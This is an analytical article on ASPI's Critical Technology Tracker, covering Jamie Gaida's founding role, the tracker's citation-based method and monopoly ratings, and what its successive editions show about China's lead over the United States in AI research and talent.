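# Jamie Gaida and ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker on the US–China AI race

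## Jamie Gaida and the origins of the tracker

The Critical Technology Tracker is a dataset that ranks countries by their scientific research in technologies with military or economic weight, from jet engines and batteries to machine learning. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, launched it in March 2023. The tracker covers only published papers and counts the 10% most cited by other scientists, which ASPI calls high-impact research. China led in 37 of 44 technologies at the launch and in 69 of 74 in the March 2026 edition. The tracker's value as a guide to the US–China AI race depends on whether a lead in papers amounts to a lead in AI, or is an early sign of one.

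Jamie Gaida was the first author of the report published with the tracker's launch. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) lists Gaida as a senior analyst, project manager and data scientist at ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre. The other three authors were Jennifer Wong-Leung, a data scientist; Stephan Robin, a researcher; and Danielle Cave, one of ASPI's directors. The title of project manager suggests that Gaida ran the work, though the author list can't show who designed each part.

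Wong Leung, Robin and Cave (2024) thanked Gaida as an external reviewer in the next full report, *ASPI’s two-decade Critical Technology Tracker*, published that August, so Gaida must have left at some point in the year and a half between the two reports. ASPI's *Funding & Team* (2026) names Wong-Leung as the tracker's "Mission Lead" and lists Gaida first among the former staff whose contributions it calls "foundational". Gaida and three co-authors therefore produced the figure of 37 out of 44, while people who continued the project afterwards produced the now more widely circulated figure of 69 out of 74.

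### ASPI, its funders and its list

The Australian government set up ASPI in 2001 to provide fresh thinking on defence and strategy. ASPI calls itself independent and non-partisan. The Department of Defence still partly funded it in 2023, as Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues acknowledged on the tracker's website at the launch.

The tracker's forerunner was a smaller Australian project on critical technologies, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet funded in 2021. Most of the tracker's initial funding came from the US State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose job was to counter foreign propaganda, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in AI and other technologies. The Australian government funded part of the August 2024 update, and its Defence Science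 and Technology Group had already shared material that helped ASPI write its database searches. In 2025 ASPI moved all its data products to subscriptions.

All of these backers have a stake in competition with China, which is a reason to read the report's policy advice with some care. It is a weaker reason to doubt the counts, because the papers come from a commercial database that ASPI does not control. However, outsiders cannot simply rerun the numbers, because ASPI keeps its search terms secret. Gaida and colleagues say this prevents anyone from gaming later editions.

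According to ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025), research for the tracker began in 2022, and the first 44 technologies came largely from a list of critical technologies that the Australian government published that year. ASPI also used the government's definitions, with minor changes. The figure "37 of 44" therefore depends in part on how Australian officials had divided technology into categories. Each technology counts equally in that figure, although the searches for the 2023 report returned 871 papers for the smallest and 526,738 for the largest.

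### Why papers, and what the 2023 report claimed for them

A citation is a reference in one scientific paper to another. The number of citations a paper receives is a rough sign of how much other researchers have used it. Older papers have had longer to be cited, so ASPI compares papers only with others of the same age. The data come from Web of Science, a commercial database of papers, their authors' institutions and their citations. For the launch, Gaida and colleagues pulled 2.2 million papers from 2018 to 2022, kept the most cited tenth in each technology, and split the credit for each paper among its authors to work out how much each country had produced.

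The ASPI team considered other measures before settling on research papers. Patents are closer to the market, but it is hard to establish which country an invention comes from and who owns it. The team could not get consistent international figures on venture capital that it trusted. National strategy documents show a country's ambitions but contain little about its output. The team thought detailed figures on research funding would have been the ideal leading indicator, but nobody had collected them consistently across countries. Papers also had advantages. Publishing conventions vary little between countries, and the records include researchers' affiliations and identifiers, which let ASPI follow people as well as results.

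The case that papers matter for technology rests mostly on patents. Gaida and colleagues cite research in which 80% of the papers in the top 0.01% by citations were later cited in patents, compared with 60% of the top 0.1% and 40% of the top 1%. Patents almost never cite papers in the bottom half. This is decent evidence that heavily cited science feeds into inventions, but the tracker counts a less select group, the top 10%, because Gaida and colleagues found that the top 1% left too few papers in some technologies.

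On this basis they argued that Western democracies were losing the technological competition. China led in 37 technologies, often with more than five times the high-impact research of its closest competitor, and the United States led in the other seven, which included quantum computing, vaccines and the design of advanced chips. They attributed China's lead to deliberate, long-term planning by the Chinese state, and said that the tracker offers "unique insights into strategy, intent and potential future capabilities". The word "potential" is an important qualification. A surge of good papers on a technology is fairly direct evidence that a country is putting effort into it, but inferring what the country will later be able to build, deploy or sell is a forecast.

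Gaida and colleagues use hypersonic flight, which is flight at more than five times the speed of sound, as their main example of forecasting. In August 2021, China's progress on nuclear-capable hypersonic missiles reportedly surprised American intelligence. China produced 48.49% of the world's high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines, a category that includes hypersonics, compared with 11.69% for the United States, and it had seven of the top ten research institutions. Gaida and colleagues argue that the missiles would have been less surprising if such a tracker had existed two years earlier.

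Perhaps so, but this is one case, chosen with hindsight. The 48.49% figure covers papers published up to 2022, so it includes work that came out after the surprise. A fair test would also include technologies in which a country published many papers but little followed.

To their credit, Gaida and colleagues give a case of that kind from the same category, Chinese-made jet engines, which had a reputation for unreliability. They concede that leading research on engines takes different skills from manufacturing them to extreme standards. They quote an external reviewer who asked whether someone who is good at origami but cannot yet make decent paper is really good at origami. They add that public data miss classified research and that they did not set out to produce a single score for scientific and technological power, but a reader who sees only the headline number will miss all these caveats.

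### What Gaida said alone

Gaida has made few public statements. APO, an online catalogue of Australian policy research, lists the 2023 report under Gaida's name. Gaida discussed the tracker with Cave on an ASPI podcast, and again in *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, a session at ASPI's technology summit, The Sydney Dialogue, that covered the method and the companies leading in AI. Gaida spoke without a co-author in *ASPI research*, an interview with Lizzi Lee for the news site The China Project, which introduced Gaida as a specialist in statistics, research ethics, data science, algorithms, software development and machine learning.

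Most of the interview follows the written report closely, including the "wake-up call" for democratic nations and the proposal for special technology visas. Gaida told Lee that high-impact research in an area does not mean a country currently has manufacturing or defence capability there. Gaida said that strong research gives early notice of what a country might be able to do "five or ten years from now".

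That statement is more useful than "potential future capabilities" because someone can check it between 2028 and 2033, counting from the spring of 2023. But it is hedged with "might" and was made in conversation, without a model or historical success rate to support it.

Gaida partly explained how China's jet engine research would turn into hardware. Gaida told Lee that China's leadership was putting money and effort into the research as part of a plan to fix the engines' reliability problems, and that it had also recognised its dependence on American and Swedish steel for the bearings. Gaida expected China to use its research advances in manufacturing, and said that Chinese-made engines were already starting to appear in fighter jets. Gaida thus saw China's research lead as partly a response to its weak engines and a sign that they might improve.

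### Five editions, and why their counts do not form a series

ASPI has updated the tracker several times since. Wong-Leung and Dannielle Pilgrim, another ASPI researcher, wrote up the September 2023 edition, which Breaking Defense covered in *Aussie researchers warn Chinese ‘overwhelmingly’ ahead in sensor research* (2023). The two most recent editions appeared as articles on The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site. They are *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), which Linus Cohen co-wrote, and *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (31 March 2026).

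| Edition | Authors | Papers from | Technologies | China leads in | Percentage of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Gaida, Wong-Leung, Robin and Cave | 2018–2022 | 44 | 37 | 84% |
| September 2023 | Wong-Leung and Pilgrim | 2018–2022 | 64 | 52 (first given as 53) | 81% |
| August 2024 | Wong-Leung, Robin and Cave | 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 | 89% |
| December 2025 | Cohen and colleagues | 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 | 89% |
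| March 2026 | ASPI | 2021–2025 | 74 | 69 | 93% |

The number of technologies in which China leads rose by 32 in three years, mostly because the tracker's list grew longer.

The number of technologies in which China led rose from 37 to 52 between March and September 2023 because ASPI added 20 technologies to the tracker. Both counts used papers from the same five years. ASPI added seven technologies in June that bear on AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, and 13 more in September, mainly in sensors and biotechnology, according to its *Our Reports*. The percentage of tracked technologies in which China led fell slightly.

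For September, Wong-Leung and Pilgrim gave 53 leads for China and 11 for the United States, but Wong Leung and colleagues later gave China 52 for the same period. Quantum sensors probably account for the difference. The March 2023 report had China leading in them, but according to Breaking Defense, the United States was ahead by September. The seven American leads from March, the three in sensors, and the two new ones in biotechnology that The Strategist's *ASPI’s critical tech tracker updates* lists add up to 12, which leaves 52 for China.

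The August 2024 update kept the list at 64 technologies but changed the method. Wong Leung and colleagues improved the search terms that decide which papers belong to which technology, cleaned up the names of institutions, and moved the window forward by a year. China took the lead in five technologies: quantum sensors (again), gravitational-force sensors, high-performance computing, space launch and advanced chip design. The totals don't show how many of these changes came from new research and how many from the revised search terms. Two of the leads were very narrow. China had 24.1% of the high-impact research in quantum sensors against 23.8% for the United States, and 20.9% against 20.8% in gravitational-force sensors.

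ASPI added ten technologies to the tracker in December 2025, and China led in eight of them. On the older list of 64, the number of technologies in which China led rose from 57 to 58, with small satellites the only gain. ASPI had also updated the whole dataset, which changed some earlier results. For example, the August 2024 report placed India in the top five for 45 technologies, but The Strategist gives the 2024 figure as 43.

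The change to March 2026 is easier to interpret because the list stayed at 74 technologies. China took the lead in three technologies that the United States had led narrowly: natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language), genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy. This is a real change, though much smaller than the rise from 37 to 69.

Wong Leung and colleagues' 2024 analysis is a better source for the long-run trend than the successive headlines, because they ran the same searches over 21 years of papers, with one list of technologies and one method throughout. The United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies in 2003–2007 and China in three. By 2013–2017 China was ahead of the United States in 28, and by 2019–2023 it led in 57. The earliest figures are uncertain because some of these technologies barely existed at the time, and a single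 well-cited paper could move a country from 20th place to second. But that uncertainty is far too small to explain the reversal, which also does not depend on the technologies ASPI has since added to the list.

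## How the tracker defines a research lead and a monopoly risk

ASPI has to decide which papers are about machine learning, and which country each belongs to, before it can say that China leads in the field. The remaining arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on these decisions.

### From a search query to a country's share

For each technology, ASPI writes a search query, a long string of terms that picks out the relevant papers in Web of Science. It is hard to catch most of them without letting in too many others. Gaida and colleagues give the example of small satellites, which engineers often call microsatellites. Geneticists use the same word for a repeating stretch of DNA, so a careless query would add a lot of cancer research to the satellite results. The team kept journal articles, conference papers and data papers, and dropped book reviews, letters and retracted papers.

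ASPI then ranks each year's papers in a technology by citations and keeps the top 10%. For 2018–2022 this left about 240,000 of the 2.2 million papers, slightly more than a tenth because ASPI keeps every paper tied at the cut-off. Papers published later in a year are at a disadvantage because they have had less time to attract citations. When the first report came out in March 2023, a paper from December 2022 had been out for at most three months but was ranked against papers from January 2022.

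The tracker then gives each paper one point, which its authors share equally. An author with posts at two institutions splits their share between them. If a paper has five authors, two working in the United States, two in China and one with a post in each country, each author gets 0.2 points and each country gets 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) explains that giving a full point to every country involved would favour papers with many authors, especially large collaborations with dozens. The tracker assigns countries by the institution's address, so a Chinese citizen working at Stanford adds to the American total.

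A country's share is its total points divided by the number of high-impact papers. In machine learning, China had 33.20% of 56,602 high-impact papers in 2018–2022, or about 18,800 points. The United States had 17.93%, or about 10,100. China's lead ratio was therefore 1.85 (33.20 ÷ 17.93).

ASPI also calculates an H-index for each country and institution, which is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. If a country's three most cited papers have 1,000, 5 and 3 citations and the rest have none, its H-index is 3. A single heavily cited paper barely raises the score, and uncited papers do not raise it at all. Where high-impact papers and the H-index put different countries first, Gaida and colleagues consider the race too close to call. The choice of measure can matter more for institutions. In advanced data analytics, two American universities made the top 20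 by high-impact papers and four by H-index.

The H-index is a sensible guard against outliers. It also relies mostly on papers that are three to five years old, so it is a partial check on the problem with the newest ones. But it uses the same searches and citations as the main ranking, so if a query lets in the wrong papers, or researchers favour their compatriots when citing, both measures will be wrong in the same direction.

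### The monopoly rule

ASPI's rating of technology monopoly risk combines the lead ratio with the number of the world's top ten institutions that are in the leading country. ASPI ranks the institutions by their high-impact papers. The rule is:

- **High:** at least 8 of the top 10 institutions and a lead ratio of at least 3.
- **Medium:** at least 5 of the top 10 institutions and a lead ratio of at least 2.
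- **Low:** anything that does not meet both conditions for medium.

These are some of the results that Gaida and colleagues published for 2018–2022, with China leading in each case:

| Technology | China's share | Runner-up's share | Lead ratio | Chinese institutions in top 10 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced radiofrequency communications | 29.65% | 9.50% | 3.12 | 8 | High |
| Advanced optical communications | 37.69% | 12.76% | 2.95 | 8 | Medium |
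| Advanced data analytics | 31.23% | 15.45% | 2.02 | 8 | Medium |
| Post-quantum cryptography | 30.98% | 13.30% | 2.3 | 4 | Low |
| Machine learning | 33.20% | 17.93% | 1.85 | 7 | Low |

Optical communications would have received a high rating if China's share had been 0.6 percentage points larger. Post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, met the medium condition for the lead ratio but had one Chinese institution too few. Machine learning had enough institutions for medium but too small a ratio. A country can therefore have a large lead and still get a low rating. ASPI gives the example of a country with 3.5 times as much high-impact research as its nearest rival but only four of the top ten institutions.

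The word "monopoly" also overstates what the tracker measures. Gaida and colleagues reason that a country with ten times as much top research as its closest competitor is more likely to make a breakthrough and then control what comes of it. That is plausible, but a monopoly normally means control over supply, and the tracker counts published papers, which competitors can read. "Research concentration" would be more accurate.

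Wong Leung and colleagues rated 24 of 64 technologies as a high monopoly risk in August 2024, up from 14 a year earlier. In its March 2026 update, ASPI gave that rating to 41 of 74. China led in all the high-risk technologies.

### How grouping changes the ratings

The number of top-ten institutions a country has depends on what ASPI treats as one institution. In 2023 it counted the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has 116 institutes across China, as a single institution. It also combined the ten campuses of the University of California, but kept the US Department of Energy's national laboratories separate.

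In 2024 ASPI split the University of California into its campuses but kept the Chinese Academy of Sciences as one institution, except for the universities it manages. It did this to match more closely the list of institutions that the journal *Nature* uses for its rankings. The University of California had been the highest-ranked American institution in machine learning, and a single campus is much less likely to rank in the top ten. The number of Chinese institutions in the machine learning top ten rose from seven to nine in that edition. ASPI also changed its searches and moved the five-year window, so the published figures don't show how much of the rise came from the regrouping.

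Counting the Chinese Academy of Sciences as one institution does not always favour China. The academy can take only one place in the top ten, whereas its larger institutes might take several, or none, if ASPI ranked them separately.

In radiofrequency communications, China's lead over the next country rose from a ratio of 3.12 to 3.3 between the 2023 and 2024 reports, but its monopoly risk rating fell from high to medium because the number of Chinese institutions in the top ten dropped from eight to six. Anyone who followed only the ratings would have thought China's position had weakened. The rating was high again by March 2026.

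Wong Leung and colleagues note that treating the European Union as one country can also change a rating, because the EU often becomes the runner-up. For 2019–2023, it came second in 30 technologies and first in two. Suppose China has 36% of the high-impact research in a technology and the United States is second with 11%, a ratio of 3.3. If the EU's members together have 15%, the ratio falls to 2.4 and a high rating is no longer possible.

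Regrouping institutions doesn't change the countries' shares, because ASPI calculates them from the authors' addresses. The count of technologies in which China leads is therefore more robust than the count of high monopoly risks.

### Equal weight for unequal fields

The headline count gives every technology equal weight, regardless of how many papers it covers. The search for "AI algorithms and hardware accelerators" returned only 2,172 papers for 2018–2022, of which 229 were high-impact. China's 36.62% share of those was about 84 papers, against about 30 for the United States, and this lead adds one to China's score. The machine learning search returned 526,738 papers, nearly a quarter of the total for all 44 technologies, and China's lead there also adds one.

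The name of the smaller category, "AI algorithms", is also misleading. Researchers published far more than 2,172 papers on AI algorithms in five years, and most of them presumably fall under machine learning. A reader who sees that China has 2.76 times the American share in this category could take that as the main result for AI, but the search behind it returned about 240 times fewer papers than the one for machine learning.

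ASPI's *Frequently Asked Questions* defends equal weighting by arguing that adding the papers together would let the largest fields dominate. This is fair, because machine learning and nanoscale materials made up 45% of the papers in 2023, so a combined total would be a poor measure of the other 42 technologies. ASPI has planned a switch on its website to let users choose between the two methods.

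The categories also overlap. ASPI lists computer vision, the analysis of images by computers, as an application of machine learning, and since late 2025 has also tracked it as a separate technology. The same paper can count toward more than one technology, and ASPI removes duplicates only when it combines all the technologies. Several Chinese leads in AI may therefore rest partly on the same papers.

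### Citations from compatriots

In *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality* (2023), Marina Zhang of the Australia-China Relations Institute objected that including self-citations makes citation counts favour large organisations. Zhang added that ASPI gives too little weight to the influence of journals and authors, and so may undervalue groundbreaking work.

Gaida and colleagues had already acknowledged that researchers tend to cite people from their own country, which helps countries that publish a lot, but said that self-citation can be legitimate. They also counted only citations from Web of Science's core collection and left out national databases such as the Chinese Science Citation Database. This excludes citations from weaker domestic journals but not citations between Chinese researchers in the core journals.

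Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, cite a Japanese government institute's finding that 62% of citations to China's top 10% of papers came from within China, compared with 24% for the United States. But a country with many researchers will get many citations from home even if nobody favours compatriots. Two recent studies tried to allow for this and came to opposite conclusions.

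Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, examined citations to 3.75 million articles in 461 leading journals from 2000 to 2021. They measured home bias by subtracting a country's share of the world's papers from the share of its citations that came from home. China got 57.2% of its citations from home, 42.3 points more than its share of papers. For the United States, the figures were 37.1% and 15.9 points. China had the largest home bias in 18 of 20 fields, and neither geographical distance nor language explained it. When they adjusted for home bias, China fell from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

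Deng and colleagues, two of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library, used a network of about 45 million papers. To estimate how often papers would cite their own country by chance, they shuffled the citations at random, keeping the publication years and the number of citations each paper gave and received. They divided the actual rate by the chance rate. Chinese papers got more citations from home than chance would predict, but China's ratio was comparatively low among the five countries they studied, and it was falling.

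The two studies disagree partly because one subtracts the share of home citations expected by chance from the actual share, while the other divides the actual share by it. Suppose chance would give a small country 5% of its citations from home and a large country 30%, and the actual figures are 15% and 57%. Division gives 3 for the small country and 1.9 for the large one, so the small country looks more biased. Subtraction gives 10 and 27 percentage points, so the large country looks more biased. Division is a reasonable way to test whether Chinese researchers behave unusually, but the number of extra citations Chinese papers receive is what matters for the tracker, and subtraction comes closer to measuring that.

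Qiu and colleagues' result is therefore the more troubling for ASPI, though it does not apply directly to the tracker's rankings. They ranked countries by total citations over two decades, while ASPI counts papers that reach the top 10% within five years. Citations from a paper's own country are also not necessarily biased, because, as Deng and colleagues point out, much of the best work to cite in a field comes from the country that leads it.

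Home bias in citations probably inflates China's shares, though nobody outside ASPI can calculate by how much. It could easily account for a lead of one or two percentage points, but it is much less likely to explain China's lead in coatings, where the 2023 ratio was almost eight to one. The machine learning ratio, 1.85, falls between these cases. Running the tracker again without domestic citations would test how much home bias matters.

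Zhang's point about journals looks weaker. Qiu and colleagues found that China's share of articles in leading computer science journals rose from 2.4% to 42.5% between 2000 and 2021. This suggests that giving more weight to prestigious journals would not remove China's lead in computing, though the evidence is not fully independent because they chose the journals partly by citation measures.

### The top 10% or the top 1%

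A paper in the top 10% most cited is good but seldom a breakthrough. For this reason, *Rank analysis of most cited publications, a new approach for research assessments* (2023) argues that the top 10% is not a correct measure of scientific leadership unless someone first shows that it gives similar results to the top 0.1% or 0.01%.

The choice of cut-off once greatly affected how China compared with the United States. *The European Union, China, and the United States in the Top-1%* (2014) found the United States far ahead in the top 1%, with China out of the competition for elite status. According to *The Globalization of Science* (2024), China had a fifth as many top 1% papers as the United States in 2010, half as many in 2015, and more by 2020, when it had about 11,000 to the United States' 8,000. These figures cover science as a whole, so they do not show who leads at the very top in AI,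 but they make it unlikely that ASPI's broad result depends on using the top 10%.

ASPI uses the wider cut-off because the top 1% would leave too few papers. That reason is sound for small fields. The top 1% in AI algorithms and hardware accelerators would be about 22 papers over five years. In machine learning it would be more than 5,000, which is enough. ASPI could publish results at both cut-offs for its larger technologies.

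### What the machine learning search catches and misses

Gaida and colleagues mention in an endnote that machine learning papers come from both computer science and medicine. Computer scientists often try to improve the algorithms, while medical researchers often apply them to practical problems. The two fields also have different citation habits, so a country that does more of its machine learning research in one of them can score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to quality. ASPI says comparing papers within one technology reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

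This caveat belongs in the main text for anyone interested in an AI race, because a heavily cited paper that uses a standard neural network to read medical scans counts as much as one that introduces a better way to train neural networks. Separate figures for computer science and medicine would help a great deal.

Another difficulty is that AI researchers often announce their main results at conferences or in preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of formal publication. ASPI counts conference papers only if Web of Science indexes the proceedings, and it does not count preprints. It also acknowledges that it misses research that companies keep private. The tracker therefore probably undercounts companies' research more than universities', since a company can release a model with a technical report and never submit the report to a journal. Even so, Google ranked first in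 natural language processing in 2023.

### Secret searches and paid access

ASPI publishes its definition of each technology but not its search terms, which strongly affect how many papers it counts. The original search for photonic sensors, which use light to measure things, found 12,342 high-impact papers for 2018–2022. Wong Leung and colleagues' revised search found no more than 1,312 in any year from 2003 to 2023, so its total for the same five years was at most 6,560, roughly half the original count.

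China's share hardly moved, however, going from 43% in the 2023 report to 45.8% in the 2024 report, which covered a window one year later. Such similar results from very different sets of papers are reassuring about large leads, but less so about narrow ones, where a shift of a few points would change the leader.

ASPI keeps its search terms secret to prevent manipulation, but that risk seems modest compared with the drawbacks of secrecy. To game the tracker, researchers would have to put the right words into their papers and get those papers into the top 10% by citations. ASPI could let independent specialists test the current searches in confidence, or publish old ones after replacing them. By comparison, Qiu and colleagues released a replication package with their study.

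The move to subscriptions has made checking even harder. The free 2023 and 2024 reports listed the top five countries' shares for every technology. ASPI (2025) now sells access to the full country and institution rankings, and says elsewhere that the revenue funds the research. Three technologies remain free to view: smart materials, supercapacitors, and mesh and infrastructure independent networks. None is an AI technology, so a reader who wants to check China's current lead in machine learning has to buy a licence or rely on the figures ASPI chooses to quote in its articles.

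## What the tracker shows for AI research and AI researchers

ASPI has released enough data outside its paywall to follow the main AI fields from 2023 to 2026, though for the two latest editions this data gives ratings for those fields instead of percentages. China has led in machine learning throughout, and its lead has grown. The United States led in natural language processing until March 2026.

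### The rankings from 2023 to 2026

The percentages below are the leader's share followed by the runner-up's.

| Technology | March 2023 | August 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | China, 33.20% to 17.93% | China, 36.5% to 15.4% | China, high risk |
| Advanced data analytics | China, 31.23% to 15.45% | China, 33.2% to 14.4% | China, high risk |
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | China, 36.62% to 13.26% | China, 30.9% to 14.0% | China |
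| Natural language processing | US, 25.73% to 23.57% | US, 24.8% to 24.1% | China |
| High-performance computing | US, 29.31% to 25.57% | China, 30.6% to 23.7% | China |
| Advanced chip design and fabrication | US, 24.18% to 21.19% | China, 24.4% to 22.5% | China |
| Adversarial AI (tricking AI systems) | Not tracked | China, 31.1% to 19.5% | China |
| Generative AI | Not tracked | Not tracked | China, high risk |
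| Computer vision | Not tracked | Not tracked | China, high risk |

In 2023 the American leads were in natural language processing and in the computing hardware that AI runs on. Gaida and colleagues described both natural language processing and machine learning as close races between the United States and China. The race was close in natural language processing, but in machine learning China already had almost twice the American share.

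China's lead ratio in machine learning rose from 1.85 to 2.4 in the August 2024 report. By March 2026, ASPI rated the field a high monopoly risk, so the ratio must have reached at least 3, the minimum for that rating. Revised searches may explain part of the first increase, but the ratio has risen each time.

By contrast, China's share of the smaller category of AI algorithms and hardware accelerators fell by almost six percentage points between the first two reports, even though four of the five years of papers were the same. New search terms could easily produce a change of that size in a category with so few papers.

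ASPI added generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and computer vision to the tracker in December 2025, and Cohen and colleagues rated both as high risk from the start. ASPI's March 2026 update also rated machine learning and data analytics as high risk, doubling the number of high-risk AI technologies to four. The United States now leads in only five of the 74 technologies (quantum computing, vaccines, atomic clocks, neuroprosthetics and geoengineering), and none of these is an AI field.

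The change of leader in natural language processing was minor by itself. Wong Leung and colleagues found no more than 1,085 high-impact papers in the field in any year up to 2023, so the American lead in their report was at most about 40 papers over five years. The longer trend is more informative, since China was not among the top five countries in the field in 2003–2007.

Chinese institutions have also moved up the rankings. The University of California ranked first in machine learning in 2023, before ASPI began ranking its campuses separately. For 2019–2023, the top five institutions were all in China, with Tsinghua University second, according to The Strategist's *Could've seen it coming*.

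A separate count also puts China first. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) covered a report on AI publications in 2024 by Digital Science, a research technology company. UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) explains that Digital Science used its own database, Dimensions. China's lead therefore does not depend on Web of Science or on ASPI's secret search terms. However, the headline compares the volume of research, which does not show whether China leads in the most cited work.

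### Yearly output and the 21-year total

The August 2024 report introduced two other ways of comparing countries. Wong Leung and colleagues counted each country's high-impact papers year by year from 2003 and kept a running total. They treat the yearly count as a measure of current effort and the total as a rough measure of accumulated knowledge.

Which country leads in chip design research depends on the period counted. In 2003 the United States produced 35 times as many high-impact papers on chip design as China did. China passed the United States in yearly output in 2021, although one passage of the report gives the year as 2020. China also led over the five years to 2023, by fewer than 20 papers. But the United States still led in the 21-year total, and Wong Leung and colleagues projected that it would stay ahead beyond 2030.

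An early lead of that kind takes a long time to erase. Suppose one country publishes 40 papers a year for 15 years while its rival publishes 10. The rival is then 450 papers behind. If it starts publishing 10 more papers a year than the leader, it will need another 45 years to catch up.

In machine learning, China passed the United States in yearly output in 2017. It is also already ahead in the 21-year total, partly because the field has grown so much. The number of high-impact papers worldwide ranged from 845 to 18,778 a year, so the years of American dominance add little to the total. In chip design, the range was only 65 to 182.

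Wong Leung and colleagues identified the crossover years from five-year averages centred on each year, which smooth out jumps in small fields. The average for 2021 covers 2019 to 2023 and was the last they could calculate from complete data, so any later crossover is a projection from the trend since 2010. They projected one for natural language processing in 2024, but also wrote that the two countries had reached parity by 2021. China's narrow lead over 2021–2025 as a whole fits either date reasonably well.

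Wong Leung and colleagues cite Taiwan to support using the running total as a measure of what a country knows. Taiwan ranked third in chip research in 2003–2007 and has since fallen to seventh, but it makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, which suggests that a country can benefit from old research for a long time.

However, the total gives a chip paper from 2003 the same weight as one from 2023. The smallest features on a chip shrank from 90 nanometres to about 2 over that period, and Wong Leung and colleagues note that every generation needs completely different processes and tools. Much of the older knowledge must therefore be obsolete. The result also depends on the starting year. ASPI now starts the total on its website in 2005, which leaves out two years when the United States dominated chip research. For a field that changes as quickly as AI, the yearly and five-year figures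 are more useful.

### American companies rank high and Chinese companies low

Google ranked first in natural language processing in both the 2023 and 2024 reports. In 2024 Meta was seventh and Microsoft eighth. The only companies based outside the United States to make the top 20 in any of the 64 technologies were Toshiba's British division, in quantum communications, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, in chip design.

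No Chinese company ranked in the top 20 for any technology, which surprised Wong Leung and colleagues. Even the telecoms giant Huawei ranked only 58th in radiofrequency communications, although China produced 30% of the field's high-impact research in 2023.

One likely reason is that public institutions do much of the research that Chinese companies use. The Chinese Academy of Sciences says its research had led to more than 2,000 companies by 2022. It established or helped to create iFlyTek, which works on AI, and Cambricon, which designs AI chips. Research that is later used in a Cambricon chip may be credited to the academy, so a low rank for Chinese companies is weak evidence that they lack good research to draw on.

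Google's position is also less secure than its rank suggests. It led in yearly output on natural language processing from 2017 to 2022, but not in 2023. Its rivals may have published more, or Google may have published less of its research. The tracker doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two would mean very different things for an AI race.

### How ASPI follows researchers between countries

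The tracker's second dataset concerns talent flow, the movement of researchers between countries over their careers. ASPI builds it from ORCID, a registry in which researchers have a unique identifier and can list their degrees and jobs. Gaida and colleagues worked as follows:

1. They took the 25% most cited papers in each technology and the first ten authors of each paper. They used a wider group than the usual top 10% because many authors have no usable career history.
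2. They matched the authors' identifiers to the registry and noted the country of each person's first degree and postgraduate degree. A doctorate took precedence over a master's.
3. They took the country of each person's current job from the address on their papers, using the first address if there were several.
4. They dropped everyone for whom any of the three countries was missing.

In machine learning, the tracker shows that the United States gains researchers at the postgraduate stage, when students arrive from abroad, and then loses many of them to China, South Korea, the European Union and elsewhere. China gains researchers at the employment stage, when more arrive for jobs than leave after their postgraduate degrees. Almost half of the researchers who took a first degree in China went abroad for postgraduate study, most often to the United States. India kept most of the people it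 had trained to postgraduate level.

If this is right, American universities train many of the people who produce China's AI research. Across all 44 technologies, Gaida and colleagues estimated that researchers with postgraduate training in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand wrote a fifth of China's high-impact papers.

### How far to trust the talent figures

The machine learning results are based on about 4% of the field's authors. Of 349,189 authors, 85,432 had given an ORCID identifier, and only 14,605 of those had a complete career history.

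ASPI's sample of 14,605 is large enough, but it was not drawn at random. Gaida and colleagues acknowledge in an endnote that they used whatever records were complete. The results will be wrong if people who move abroad are more or less likely than others to fill in their histories. Suppose 30% of researchers from a country study abroad, and those who do are twice as likely to have a complete record. The sample would then put the figure at 46%. Nobody knows the size or direction of the real bias, so the "almost half" figure may be too high or too low.

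The sample may also miss many researchers in China. In the 2023 data, the United States and China employed about equal shares of the researchers in advanced data analytics, yet China's share of the high-impact papers was twice the runner-up's. The same mismatch appeared in December 2025, when Cohen and colleagues looked at who wrote the top 1% and top 10% of papers across all technologies. The United States employed the largest share of both groups of researchers, even though China led in 66 of the 74 technologies.

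Researchers in China might each write more of these papers. Americans might also appear more often as one of many co-authors, and a co-author counts fully in a tally of people but only fractionally in a tally of papers. Or fewer researchers in China may have complete ORCID records. ASPI could settle much of this by publishing the percentage of authors it matches in each country. Until then, the finding that America employs the most top researchers is less secure than the finding that China produces the most top papers.

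For smaller fields, there is too little data to conclude much. Gaida and colleagues report a significant brain drain from India in AI algorithms and hardware accelerators, but they had only 116 complete histories for the whole world. Even in a random sample of that size, a country with 20% of the researchers could easily appear to have 13% or 27%.

Gaida and colleagues point out another weakness in the published charts, which show how many people move between countries at each stage but don't follow individuals from one stage to the next. The charts therefore can't establish how many Chinese students went home after postgraduate study in America. The flow from America to China at that point would look the same if those students had all stayed and Americans had moved to China instead, though returning students are a far more likely explanation.

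This limit comes from the charts, not the underlying data, because ASPI has all three countries for every person in the sample. Gaida and colleagues did trace complete paths for aircraft engines, where 68.6% of the high-impact authors working in China had also trained there. Judging by the percentages they give, that result comes from 51 people. The machine learning sample is much larger, and a count of returnees from it would be more useful than the chart.

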